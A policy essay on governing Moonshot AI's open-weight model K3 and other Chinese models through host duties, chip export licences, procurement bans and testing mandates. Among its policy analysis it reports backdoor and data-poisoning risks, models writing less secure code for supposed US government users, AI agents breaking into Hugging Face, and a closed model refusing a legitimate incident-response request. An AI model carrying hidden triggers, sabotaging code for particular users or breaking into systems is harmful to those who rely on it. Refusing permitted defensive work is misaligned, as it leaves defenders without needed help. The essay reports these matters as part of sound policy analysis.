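Renting enough chips to run K3 is not very expensive. The day after Moonshot published the weights, the chip rental company Hyperstack (2026) ran K3 on 32 H100s, which cost $64 an hour, $1,536 a day or about $560,000 a year. The H100 is an older chip that was not on the official list of supported hardware. Buying chips makes sense only for heavy users. At an assumed $30,000 per H200, 16 chips would cost $480,000 before servers, network and electricity.

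A user willing to wait could run K3 on cheaper hardware. K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, according to Moonshot AI's model card. (At that figure, K3 crossed the EU's compute threshold if Moonshot trained it on more than about 16 trillion tokens.) Different tokens use different parameters, so all of them have to be available, but they could be kept in a server's ordinary memory, which is much cheaper. At 4 bits per parameter, the computer would have to read 52 gigabytes per token. If its memory delivers 500 gigabytes a second, K3 could produce at most about ten tokens a second, and a million tokens would take more than a day. That is too slow for a popular service, but a small criminal group might accept it.

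### Who runs Chinese models for customers

The large American clouds have offered Chinese models since at least early 2025, when Amazon, Microsoft and Google all made DeepSeek's R1 available to their customers. Specialist inference providers such as Together AI and Fireworks AI sell access to many open models, and NVIDIA has offered Moonshot AI's K3 on its own website since 20 August 2026. Routing services such as OpenRouter send these providers more customers.

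Nobody appears to publish reliable market shares for these hosts. OpenRouter's usage figures don't show which companies ran the models. Regulators could get this data cheaply by requiring hosts to report how many tokens they process with each large model.

K3's larger hosts need an agreement with Moonshot, so Moonshot probably knows more about the model's hosts than any government does. Its licence for Kimi K2 was less strict and, as Willison points out, only required large companies to display the model's name. A regulator could ask American hosts for copies of their agreements with Moonshot.

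Some of Moonshot's partners also seem to have had early access to K3. vLLM supported the model on the day the weights came out, having announced its preparations a week earlier. Inferact, the company that wrote the announcement with the vLLM team, had already trained a small companion model that speeds K3 up by using its internal states. It almost certainly needed access to K3 to do this. If outside engineers can work with a model before publication, outside testers could too. A government could forbid companies within its reach from helping to prepare a launch unless an approved tester also had access.

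### A duty to check before offering a model

No EU or US law appears to require a host to check, before selling access to a model, whether anyone has tested it for dangerous capabilities. Such a duty would be simpler to carry out than the testing gate at a hub, because a host chooses its models and may offer only a few dozen.

Before adding K3 to its catalogue, a host would identify the files and look for a tester's certificate, as a hub would, so one test would serve both.

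If K3 had no certificate, the host would refuse to run it. If a test had found that K3 was dangerous, the host would have more options than a hub, because it controls the servers. It could put filters around the model, limit it to customers it has checked, or cut off someone who seems to be planning an attack. These are most of the controls that Moonshot gave up when it published the weights. They can also work on a version of K3 that no longer refuses requests. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of controls on models in use, notes that further training can remove safeguards inside a model but that controls outside it can survive.

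Identifying customers is harder. Ansari points out that proposals for identity checks were designed for the few large companies that rent chips for training, whereas hosts receive huge numbers of small, automated requests. A malicious user could also spread requests over several accounts. It would be more practical to check the account holder once, and to require proof of identity only for heavy use or for models found dangerous in testing. When requests come through OpenRouter, a routing service, the host sees OpenRouter as its customer, so OpenRouter would have to make the checks.

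Hosts would also have to record which version of a model they ran, which certificate they relied on and who the customer was, but they would not have to keep customers' prompts. American exporters already have to keep records for at least five years, according to Mondaq's *Updates On Export Controls Impacting AI & Advanced Computing* (2026).

Most of the necessary technology exists. Ansari rated 20 controls of this kind and found that companies already use the underlying technology for 15 of them. The ratings are one person's judgement, based on evidence from four vendors, although a second rater checked seven controls and gave five of them the same rating. Ansari also found that none of the 20 was adequate against a state that ran the model itself.

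### Companies that rent out bare machines

A company that rents out machines knows how many chips a customer uses and for how long, but usually not what runs on them. Lambda, one such company, publishes a guide to running K3 on 16 of its chips. The customer downloads the weights, starts the software and chooses the model's name on the server. Lambda's example uses "kimi-k3", but the customer could enter any name.

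A 1.56-terabyte download to a group of 16 linked chips might look suspicious, but many legitimate projects look similar. The rental company could search its customers' storage for files with known hashes, but many customers would object, and anyone who expected the search could encrypt the files. Some newer chips can also encrypt data while they process it, so even the machine's owner can't read it.

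| | Host that offers K3 by name | Company that rents out machines |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the model | The host | The customer |
| Can it check the files? | Yes | Only by searching the customer's storage |
| Can it filter requests? | Yes | No |
| Reasonable duty | Check for a certificate before offering the model | Verify large customers, ban untested models by contract, and act on specific warnings |

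The weaker duty would still help the police. If an attack used K3 on rented chips, the rental company could tell them who had paid, provided it had checked the customer's identity properly. A rule for rentals of 16 or more linked H200s would cover the standard K3 set-up without affecting most small customers, but it would miss every smaller model.

Many companies, such as Amazon, both sell access to named models and rent out machines, so a law should attach the duty to the service, not the company.

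### The hosting order the White House considered

In 2025 the Trump administration considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any resulting breaches, according to Axios. In September 2026 it was reportedly also considering liability for hosts, but no such order was in force by early December.

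A host could not honestly give that guarantee for K3, because testers cannot rule out a hidden trigger in the weights. A cautious company would therefore stop offering Chinese models, while a smaller one with little to lose might accept the liability. A company that bought insurance might have to test K3 first so that the insurer knew what it was covering, and the order could then have led to testing even though it did not require any.

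The order would have been a poor substitute for a testing mandate, though. Axios describes liability for breaches, which suggests the administration worried mainly about Chinese models exposing their users' data or systems. That liability might not have covered a customer's use of K3 to attack someone else. The order also would not have covered untested American models, and officials would have had to decide whether an American adaptation of Qwen counts as Chinese.

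A better rule would apply to models from every country and protect hosts, like hubs, if they had checked for a valid certificate. Hosts would then have a reason to press Moonshot for a test. Moonshot might listen to them more than to a regulator because they bring it customers.

Axios reports that the Commerce Department also considered putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations. Listing Moonshot would make it harder for Moonshot to get American technology, but would not obviously stop an American host from running weights it already had. Two other federal offices considered only advising against the use of Chinese models.

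### The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

American export controls have kept NVIDIA's best chips out of China, but Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries. The Commerce Department did not treat selling computing capacity as an export, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A new rule, in effect since 19 November 2026, largely closes this route.

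National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100, that gives:

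- One chip: 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800
- Number of chips at the limit: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

A data centre operator that starts renting this much capacity to a Chinese company needs permission, even if it had no part in importing the chips, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Suppliers must ask data centres about their customers. If a data centre refuses to answer, the supplier is presumed to know of a violation, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). VOA reports that some operators already serving Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission.

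The licence requirement doesn't depend on whether anyone has tested the model. A company in Frankfurt that runs K3 for German customers probably needs no licence, because the computing power goes to Germans. That could change if its agreement with Moonshot meant it was arguably working for Moonshot. The rule covers some intermediaries, but Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes these as companies that train or supply models for customers in the restricted countries.

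The limit is also far too high to affect someone who only wants to run K3. Sixteen H200s, which have the same peak speed as H100s, use about 2 percent of it. Even a Chinese company could rent enough chips for more than 40 copies without reaching the limit. The limit would constrain training, though. A training run of 2 × 10^25 operations, roughly the size estimated for K3, would take 750 chips about two years at 4 × 10^14 useful operations per chip per second.

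The rule seems to hurt Moonshot. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, says that Moonshot rents computing power for training and prefers foreign providers. If it lost access to all of them, it would expect at least 12 months between major releases, instead of six, and its next flagship model, Kimi K4, might not appear until around mid-2027. A delay would give governments more time to prepare but no information about what K4 can do.

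The rule also formally repealed the Biden administration's unenforced export controls on model weights. The legal basis for the rule is uncertain. WilmerHale notes that Commerce had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests the department doubted it already had that power. Congress has not passed the bill.

### Could access to chips depend on testing?

Commerce reviews these licence applications case by case, so it could make testing a condition. For example, it could license a data centre in Malaysia to serve Moonshot only if Moonshot gives each new flagship model to an approved tester at least 30 days before publishing it. If Moonshot published K4 without a test, the data centre would have to stop serving Moonshot.

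Under a January 2026 rule, Commerce considers licences to sell chips such as the H200 to China if an independent American laboratory has tested the chips, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) adds that exporters must also check their customers and guard against remote access. The rule shows that Commerce can make outside testing a condition of a licence, although the laboratory tests the chips and not the models trained on them.

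Testing models would also fit the department's stated concerns. In May 2025 it warned that training models for Chinese companies could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). A biological-weapons test would give officials better evidence about that risk than where the developer is headquartered.

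The threat of losing its foreign computing power is probably the strongest pressure the United States could put on Moonshot. A test would delay K4 by about a month, while losing all of that computing power could delay K4 by six months or more. Moonshot could ignore a US fine much more easily than it could replace the chips.

Officials who want to slow Chinese AI would object that granting the licence helps a Chinese competitor, and would prefer to refuse it. But a developer that can never get a licence gains nothing by cooperating, so the government must choose between slowing Chinese developers down and getting them to test. Beijing might also forbid Moonshot to show an unreleased model to a tester chosen by Washington. A private tester in a third country could reduce that problem.

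The condition would also not affect developers that don't need American chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, said that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on foreign data centres, while Zhipu (also called Z.ai) and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to use its chips. He called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can support long training runs. If it can, the United States will lose much of this leverage.

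European governments may gain some leverage in the meantime. The Business Times reports that Moonshot has stepped up its efforts to rent computing power in Europe. If it paid a European data centre in advance, the Commission might be able to collect a fine from that money. The EU could also make testing a condition of large rentals, though it would probably need a new law.

### Where a duty on hosts stops working

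Foreign hosts are the most obvious gap. Gomes cites a 2024 count of 49 cloud regions (groups of data centres) offering AI chips in China and the United States combined, and 52 in the rest of the world. American companies run many of the foreign regions, so American law could reach those too. Gomes also cites an estimate that the United States has about three quarters of the world's AI supercomputing power. A duty on American hosts could therefore affect much of the market, but a criminal who needs 16 chips can find them almost anywhere.

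Companies can also buy the hardware and run the models without a cloud provider. Dell, for example, lists a server with B300 chips as compatible with K3. A government could require sellers to check who buys such servers, but it would be much harder to find out what a buyer runs on them a year later.

Large models are also getting easier to run. The 2.5-bit copy of K3 takes up 965 gigabytes, so its weights fit on seven H200s, and the model could run on one server instead of two. Developers can also train smaller models to do the same work, sometimes by distillation. Z.ai claims that GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, matches models three or four times its size. If so, a model roughly as capable as K3 would need only three H200s for its weights at 4 bits.

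Hardware costs have also fallen by about 30 percent a year, according to figures cited by Gomes. At that rate, the chips that Hyperstack rented out for $64 an hour would rent for about $31 after two years, even if nobody made the model smaller. The price of a given level of model performance has fallen much faster, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. A size limit for hosts that works for K3 would therefore need regular revision, and it would eventually cover machines that ordinary businesses keep in their offices.

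Customer privacy limits how closely hosts can monitor use. Many companies choose open models because they don't want a developer to see their documents, and Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests intrudes on users more than monitoring training does. Checking a model's files and certificate involves no customer data, so lawmakers could require it of every host and require prompt monitoring only for models that a test has found dangerous. If hosts had to monitor every prompt, law-abiding customers would have a good reason to buy their own servers, and the government would lose track of them too.

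## Making testing a condition of commercial use and government purchase

A government can also forbid companies and public agencies to use a model that has not passed a test. This could work even if Moonshot ignored the government, because a bank or a ministry is easy to find and has a lot to lose. So far, though, American bans and bills of this kind depend on where a model comes from, so they would keep Kimi K3 out of government offices even if it had passed every test, while allowing an untested American model.

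### From device bans to market access

The narrowest rule is a device ban, which forbids public employees to use a product on government computers. Technicians usually enforce it by blocking the product's website. The US Department of Agriculture has blocked DeepSeek's website since 28 January 2025 and had stopped one attempt to reach it by late June, according to FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it’s happened*. But blocking the website doesn't stop employees from using another company's software that runs on DeepSeek's weights.

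Under a procurement rule, a government agency can refuse to buy software that contains a particular model, or forbid contractors to use the model for government work. Sector rules work through a regulator that already inspects an industry. A bank supervisor, for example, could require banks to use only tested models to approve payments. The broadest rule would make testing a condition of market access, which Just Security proposes for all capable models, American and Chinese. Nobody could offer such a model in the United States until it had passed tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, and the government could withdraw it if later tests found a flaw.

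Any of these rules could rely on the same certificate that a model hub or host would ask for. If Moonshot didn't cooperate, a buyer could pay an approved tester to examine K3. But the first buyer would bear the whole cost and its competitors could use the result for free, so a public body would probably have to pay for tests of the most popular models. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an essay by a former State Department official, estimates that $60 million a year would fund a strong CAISI that regularly tested Chinese models.

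A market condition also gives a developer a reason to test before release. Suppose American customers bring Moonshot $10 million a month, and a test costs $2 million and delays a launch by one month. Testing would cost Moonshot about $12 million once, while refusing would cost it $120 million a year. A laboratory with no American income would lose nothing by refusing.

### The bans on DeepSeek

Several governments restricted DeepSeek within weeks of it becoming suddenly popular in January 2025. Australia and Taiwan barred it from government devices. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked it because they feared data leaks, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). In the United States, the Navy, NASA, the Commerce Department and states including Texas and Virginia introduced their own bans, as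 NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems* reports.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) extended the ban to all civilian federal agencies on 24 July 2026 but did not publish its order until 19 October, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*. Agencies must stop buying from DeepSeek and remove its products and other companies' tools built on its technology. An agency can request an exception, for example because it needs the product for a critical task, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). A good test result alone would not be enough.

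DHS's reasons mostly concern DeepSeek's own app and online service. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) reports that DHS cited servers in China, the collection of personal data and flaws in the iPhone app. These concerns hardly apply to an agency that runs the weights on American servers and sends nothing to China. DHS also warned that the models themselves might contain malware, but the research it cited was about the app.

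CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* points out that DeepSeek is the only Chinese developer the order names. The order therefore doesn't stop agencies from using K3 or Qwen. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that in September Reuters found an Alibaba model helping visitors search proposed regulations on a US government website.

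### Bills that turn on origin

Members of both parties introduced the No Adversarial AI Act in June 2025. Under the bill, a federal council would list AI models from adversary countries, and agencies could not buy or use them without an exemption from Congress or the White House budget office. According to PYMNTS, the council could remove a product from the list given credible evidence that no foreign adversary controls or influences it. The developer would have to prove who controls the model, and tests of what the model can do would be irrelevant.

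Gottheimer and the Republican Nick LaLota introduced the more specific CHINA FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670) on 1 October 2026. MeriTalk reports that it would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. Gottheimer's other bill, the American AI Security Act, instead depends on an NSA review of the model's capabilities.

On 20 November, after a seven-month investigation, two House committees recommended going further. They want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work, and to remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure such as power grids, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. They would also bar recipients of federal cybersecurity grants from spending the money on Chinese models.

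| Measure | Depends on | Whom it binds | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DHS order on DeepSeek | Developer | Civilian federal agencies and their suppliers | In force |
| No Adversarial AI Act | Origin | Federal agencies | Not passed |
| CHINA FIREWALL Act | Origin | Federal agencies and their software suppliers | Sent to a House committee |
| House committees' proposals | Origin | Agencies, contractors and critical infrastructure | Recommendations only |
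| General market access | Test result | Anyone offering a capable model | Proposal in an essay |

Both bills will lapse in January unless Congress passes them first. The two Republicans who led the House investigation will also lose their chairmanships, but the new majority may well take up the idea again because both bills had Democratic sponsors.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

Calls for restrictions grew in July 2026, when American officials accused Moonshot of building K3 partly by distillation, using answers from Anthropic's Fable 5. Moonshot denied this and credited its own innovations. Just Security quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thinks the timing makes it likely that Fable 5 "had no impact as a distillation teacher". Anthropic had switched Fable 5 off for everyone in the second half of June, and K3 launched on 16 July, so Moonshot would have had very little time to use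 its answers.

The general accusation against Chinese developers is better supported. In September the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, described industrial-scale distillation campaigns and named six companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba. ExecutiveGov reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. If the accusation is true, it is a reason to punish a developer, but it does little to help a hospital choose a safe model, since an honestly made model can still be good at designing pathogens.

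Officials considered several punishments, including putting Moonshot on the Entity List and having the president declare an emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and restrict transactions involving Chinese models. Representative Bill Huizenga had drafted legislation in April that pointed to both tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusations and threatened countermeasures. By November the administration had not restricted or punished Chinese AI companies over the issue, according to The Straits Times.

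American industry mostly opposed broad restrictions. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and others backed an open letter on 24 July asking the government to preserve access to downloadable models, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026). Just Security describes an appeal from 179 AI companies, later joined by OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon, for continued access "with proportionate safeguards". Many of these companies have a financial interest in open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and start-ups save a lot of money by using them.

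Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a blanket ban and asked for controls based on a model's capability and the risk of misuse. The company wants safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, as well as tighter chip controls and action against distillation. Just Security supports the tests but objects that the distillation policy would remove Anthropic's main open competitors based on unproven allegations. Anthropic would gain customers if K3 disappeared, but that doesn't make its argument for testing wrong, and the tests would apply to its own models too.

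### Can a test replace a rule about origin?

The best argument for an origin rule is that tests can miss deliberate sabotage. Senator Tom Cotton wrote to the commerce secretary that Chinese models may contain backdoors and that "auditing produces limited assurances", according to Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*. Chinese law requires companies to help the state's intelligence services, and repeated ordinary tests could fail to find a hidden trigger in the weights. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* cites research in which as few as 250 poisoned training documents created a backdoor. It also acknowledges that there is no public evidence of a state-planted backdoor in a Chinese model.

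Some differences do show up in tests. In June 2026 the consulting firm Booz Allen told four Chinese coding models that the user worked for the US government, and three of them then wrote code with more security flaws. Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130 percent. An agency should avoid a model that does this, whether the cause is sabotage or an accident of training. It could identify such a model by testing, without a rule about nationality.

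Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, finds the House committees vague about specific dangers and points out that any AI system can have hard-to-detect flaws. This criticism is fair for ordinary companies. In a weapons system or an intelligence agency, an undetectable trigger could be disastrous even if it is unlikely, so a rule about origin seems reasonable there. The risk is much smaller for a company that uses Qwen to answer questions about holiday bookings.

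*Test, Standardize, Restrict* combines the two approaches. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, would write standards for trustworthy models, large buyers would adopt them voluntarily, and procurement rules would later make them binding. NIST's guidance on protecting sensitive government information became a condition of defence contracts in this way. The Commerce Department could then use the test results to bar American firms from hosting particular models. It has already banned one Russian company's antivirus software and a category of Chinese technology for connected cars.

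The essay predicts that no Chinese model would come close to passing. That depends heavily on the standards, which would measure ideological alignment with a foreign adversary as well as resistance to hijacking. GLM-5.2 withstood the known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried, so it might pass that part. A model can repeat Beijing's position on Taiwan without being useful to a terrorist. If lawmakers put both questions into one test, a buyer could not tell from a failing mark which problem the model has.

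### What exclusion would have cost Hugging Face

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face asked an American closed model to help analyse the attack. The model refused because its safeguards treated the request as an attempt at hacking. Hugging Face then ran the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on its own servers and used it to investigate and respond. If American law had forbidden companies to use Chinese models, Hugging Face would have lost a tool it urgently needed.

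An American open model might have done the same work, and the closed model's developer could have offered verified defenders a version that refuses less. A strict capability test could also have excluded GLM-5.2, since analysing an attack takes much the same skills as carrying one out. Either kind of rule therefore needs an exception for security teams, granted in advance because they can't wait weeks for permission during a break-in.

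### Finding a Chinese model inside a product

A buyer often can't tell which model a product contains. The coding company Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, but its customers see only the name Composer. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) warn that companies can adapt a model, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing its origin. They consider such models far harder to trace than the Huawei equipment that Congress paid $5 billion to remove from American networks.

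The easiest method is for the buyer to require the seller to list every base model, fine-tuned version and adapter in the product, with its source, licence, file hashes and hosting location. TechRepublic recommends that companies keep such records for their own systems. If the seller shares the weights, the buyer can compare them with the fingerprints of known models. If the product runs on the seller's servers, the buyer sees only its answers. Asking the model who made it proves little, because a developer can train it to give any name.

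Federal contractors already have a duty of this kind. When the government issues an exclusion order such as the one on DeepSeek, contractors with a standard clause in their contracts must make a "reasonable inquiry" and report any banned product they find, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG*. The clause does not require an audit. A contractor that asks its suppliers has probably met the duty even if they answer falsely, so the duty's effectiveness depends on the suppliers' own records.

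It is also unclear which models count as "developed using DeepSeek implementations". An American company could train its own model on answers from DeepSeek without using any of DeepSeek's weights, and fingerprinting the weights would not settle whether that model counts. A test-based rule avoids the question because the agency only has to know whether this version of the model passed.

The Treasury and the White House science office have discussed making companies such as Airbnb, whose customer-service agent runs on Qwen, disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Officials hope that publicity will discourage such use without a new ban. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* calls labels meaningless unless the public can also see a thorough evaluation. Customers would learn much more from a label that also gave the model's test result. Pressure alone already has some effect. Cursor,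 Anysphere's coding platform, told the House committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Cursor's new owner, SpaceX, also develops rival models, so politics may not be the only reason.

### Whether trade law allows it

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules leave governments the most freedom over their own purchases. The main WTO agreements largely exempt government procurement, and China is not part of the separate agreement that opens public contracts to foreign suppliers. The DHS order and the CHINA FIREWALL Act are therefore fairly safe from a WTO challenge.

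A ban on private companies' use of Chinese models would be harder to defend, because WTO members generally may not treat one member's products worse than another's. The United States would have to rely on the exception for essential security interests. In 2019 a WTO panel ruled that it could review such claims, but the United States disputes this. The United States could stall a ruling against it by appealing, because the WTO's appeals body has lacked the members to hear cases since December 2019. Such a ruling might therefore change little, though China could still retaliate.

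A safety test is much easier to justify under trade rules if it applies equally to every country's models. Governments may set safety requirements for imports if the requirements are not disguised protectionism and restrict trade no more than necessary. A test that marked models down for repeating Chinese political views would be harder to defend on those grounds. It is also unsettled whether a free download counts as a good, a service or neither, and the answer affects which trade rules apply.

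American law creates further obstacles. The emergency-powers act does not let the president block imports of "informational materials", and judges relied partly on that exception when they stopped a ban on TikTok in 2020. Moonshot could argue that weights qualify. Just Security suggests that companies that believe their technology was stolen complain to the International Trade Commission, which can exclude infringing imports. But a federal appeals court held in 2015 that the commission's power covers physical articles and not files sent over the internet, so the commission probably could not stop anyone from downloading K3.

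### Tested American models as an alternative

American companies choose Chinese models mostly because they are cheap and easy to adapt. Uren reports that in August 2026, 60 percent of American requests on OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, and that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. A government could much more easily get buyers to prefer tested models if a good one were available at a similar price.

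The leading American laboratories want an exemption from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. The Manhattan Institute proposes granting it on the condition that they publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, each after an independent evaluation of its risks. Developers could then plan around the next release, and many hosts would compete to run the models, which would push prices towards the cost of computing.

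The House committees also recommend a national programme with public computing power, shared evaluation facilities and lawful access to frontier models for training. Uren thinks an American alternative would be more useful than obstructing Chinese models. American open models such as Nvidia's Nemotron and Meta's Muse Glimmer already exist, but the committees found that none matches the Chinese ones on both price and performance.

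The programme needs models that are good enough to win customers from K3 and safe enough to publish permanently. The Manhattan Institute thinks such models exist but admits that the range is narrow. If an evaluator rejects the strongest candidates, developers may keep using an untested Chinese model that performs better. If the evaluator is too lenient in order to compete, the programme will add to the danger it was meant to reduce. The laboratories may also refuse the deal, since each open release would compete with the models they sell. The programme would probably work best for everyday programming and office work, where buyers don't need the most capable model.

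### People the rules do not reach

The DHS order leaves private companies and individuals free to use DeepSeek. Even a condition on all commercial use would not cover hobbyists who run small models at home or researchers who download weights to study them. Few governments would want to inspect home computers, and most of these users do no harm.

A more serious problem is that these conditions don't cover criminals. In late September and early October 2026, hackers broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China cite public reports that the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. South Korean ministries had blocked DeepSeek on their own computers more than a year and a half earlier. A law limiting South Korean banks to tested models would not have prevented the break-ins either, because the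 attacker chose the model.
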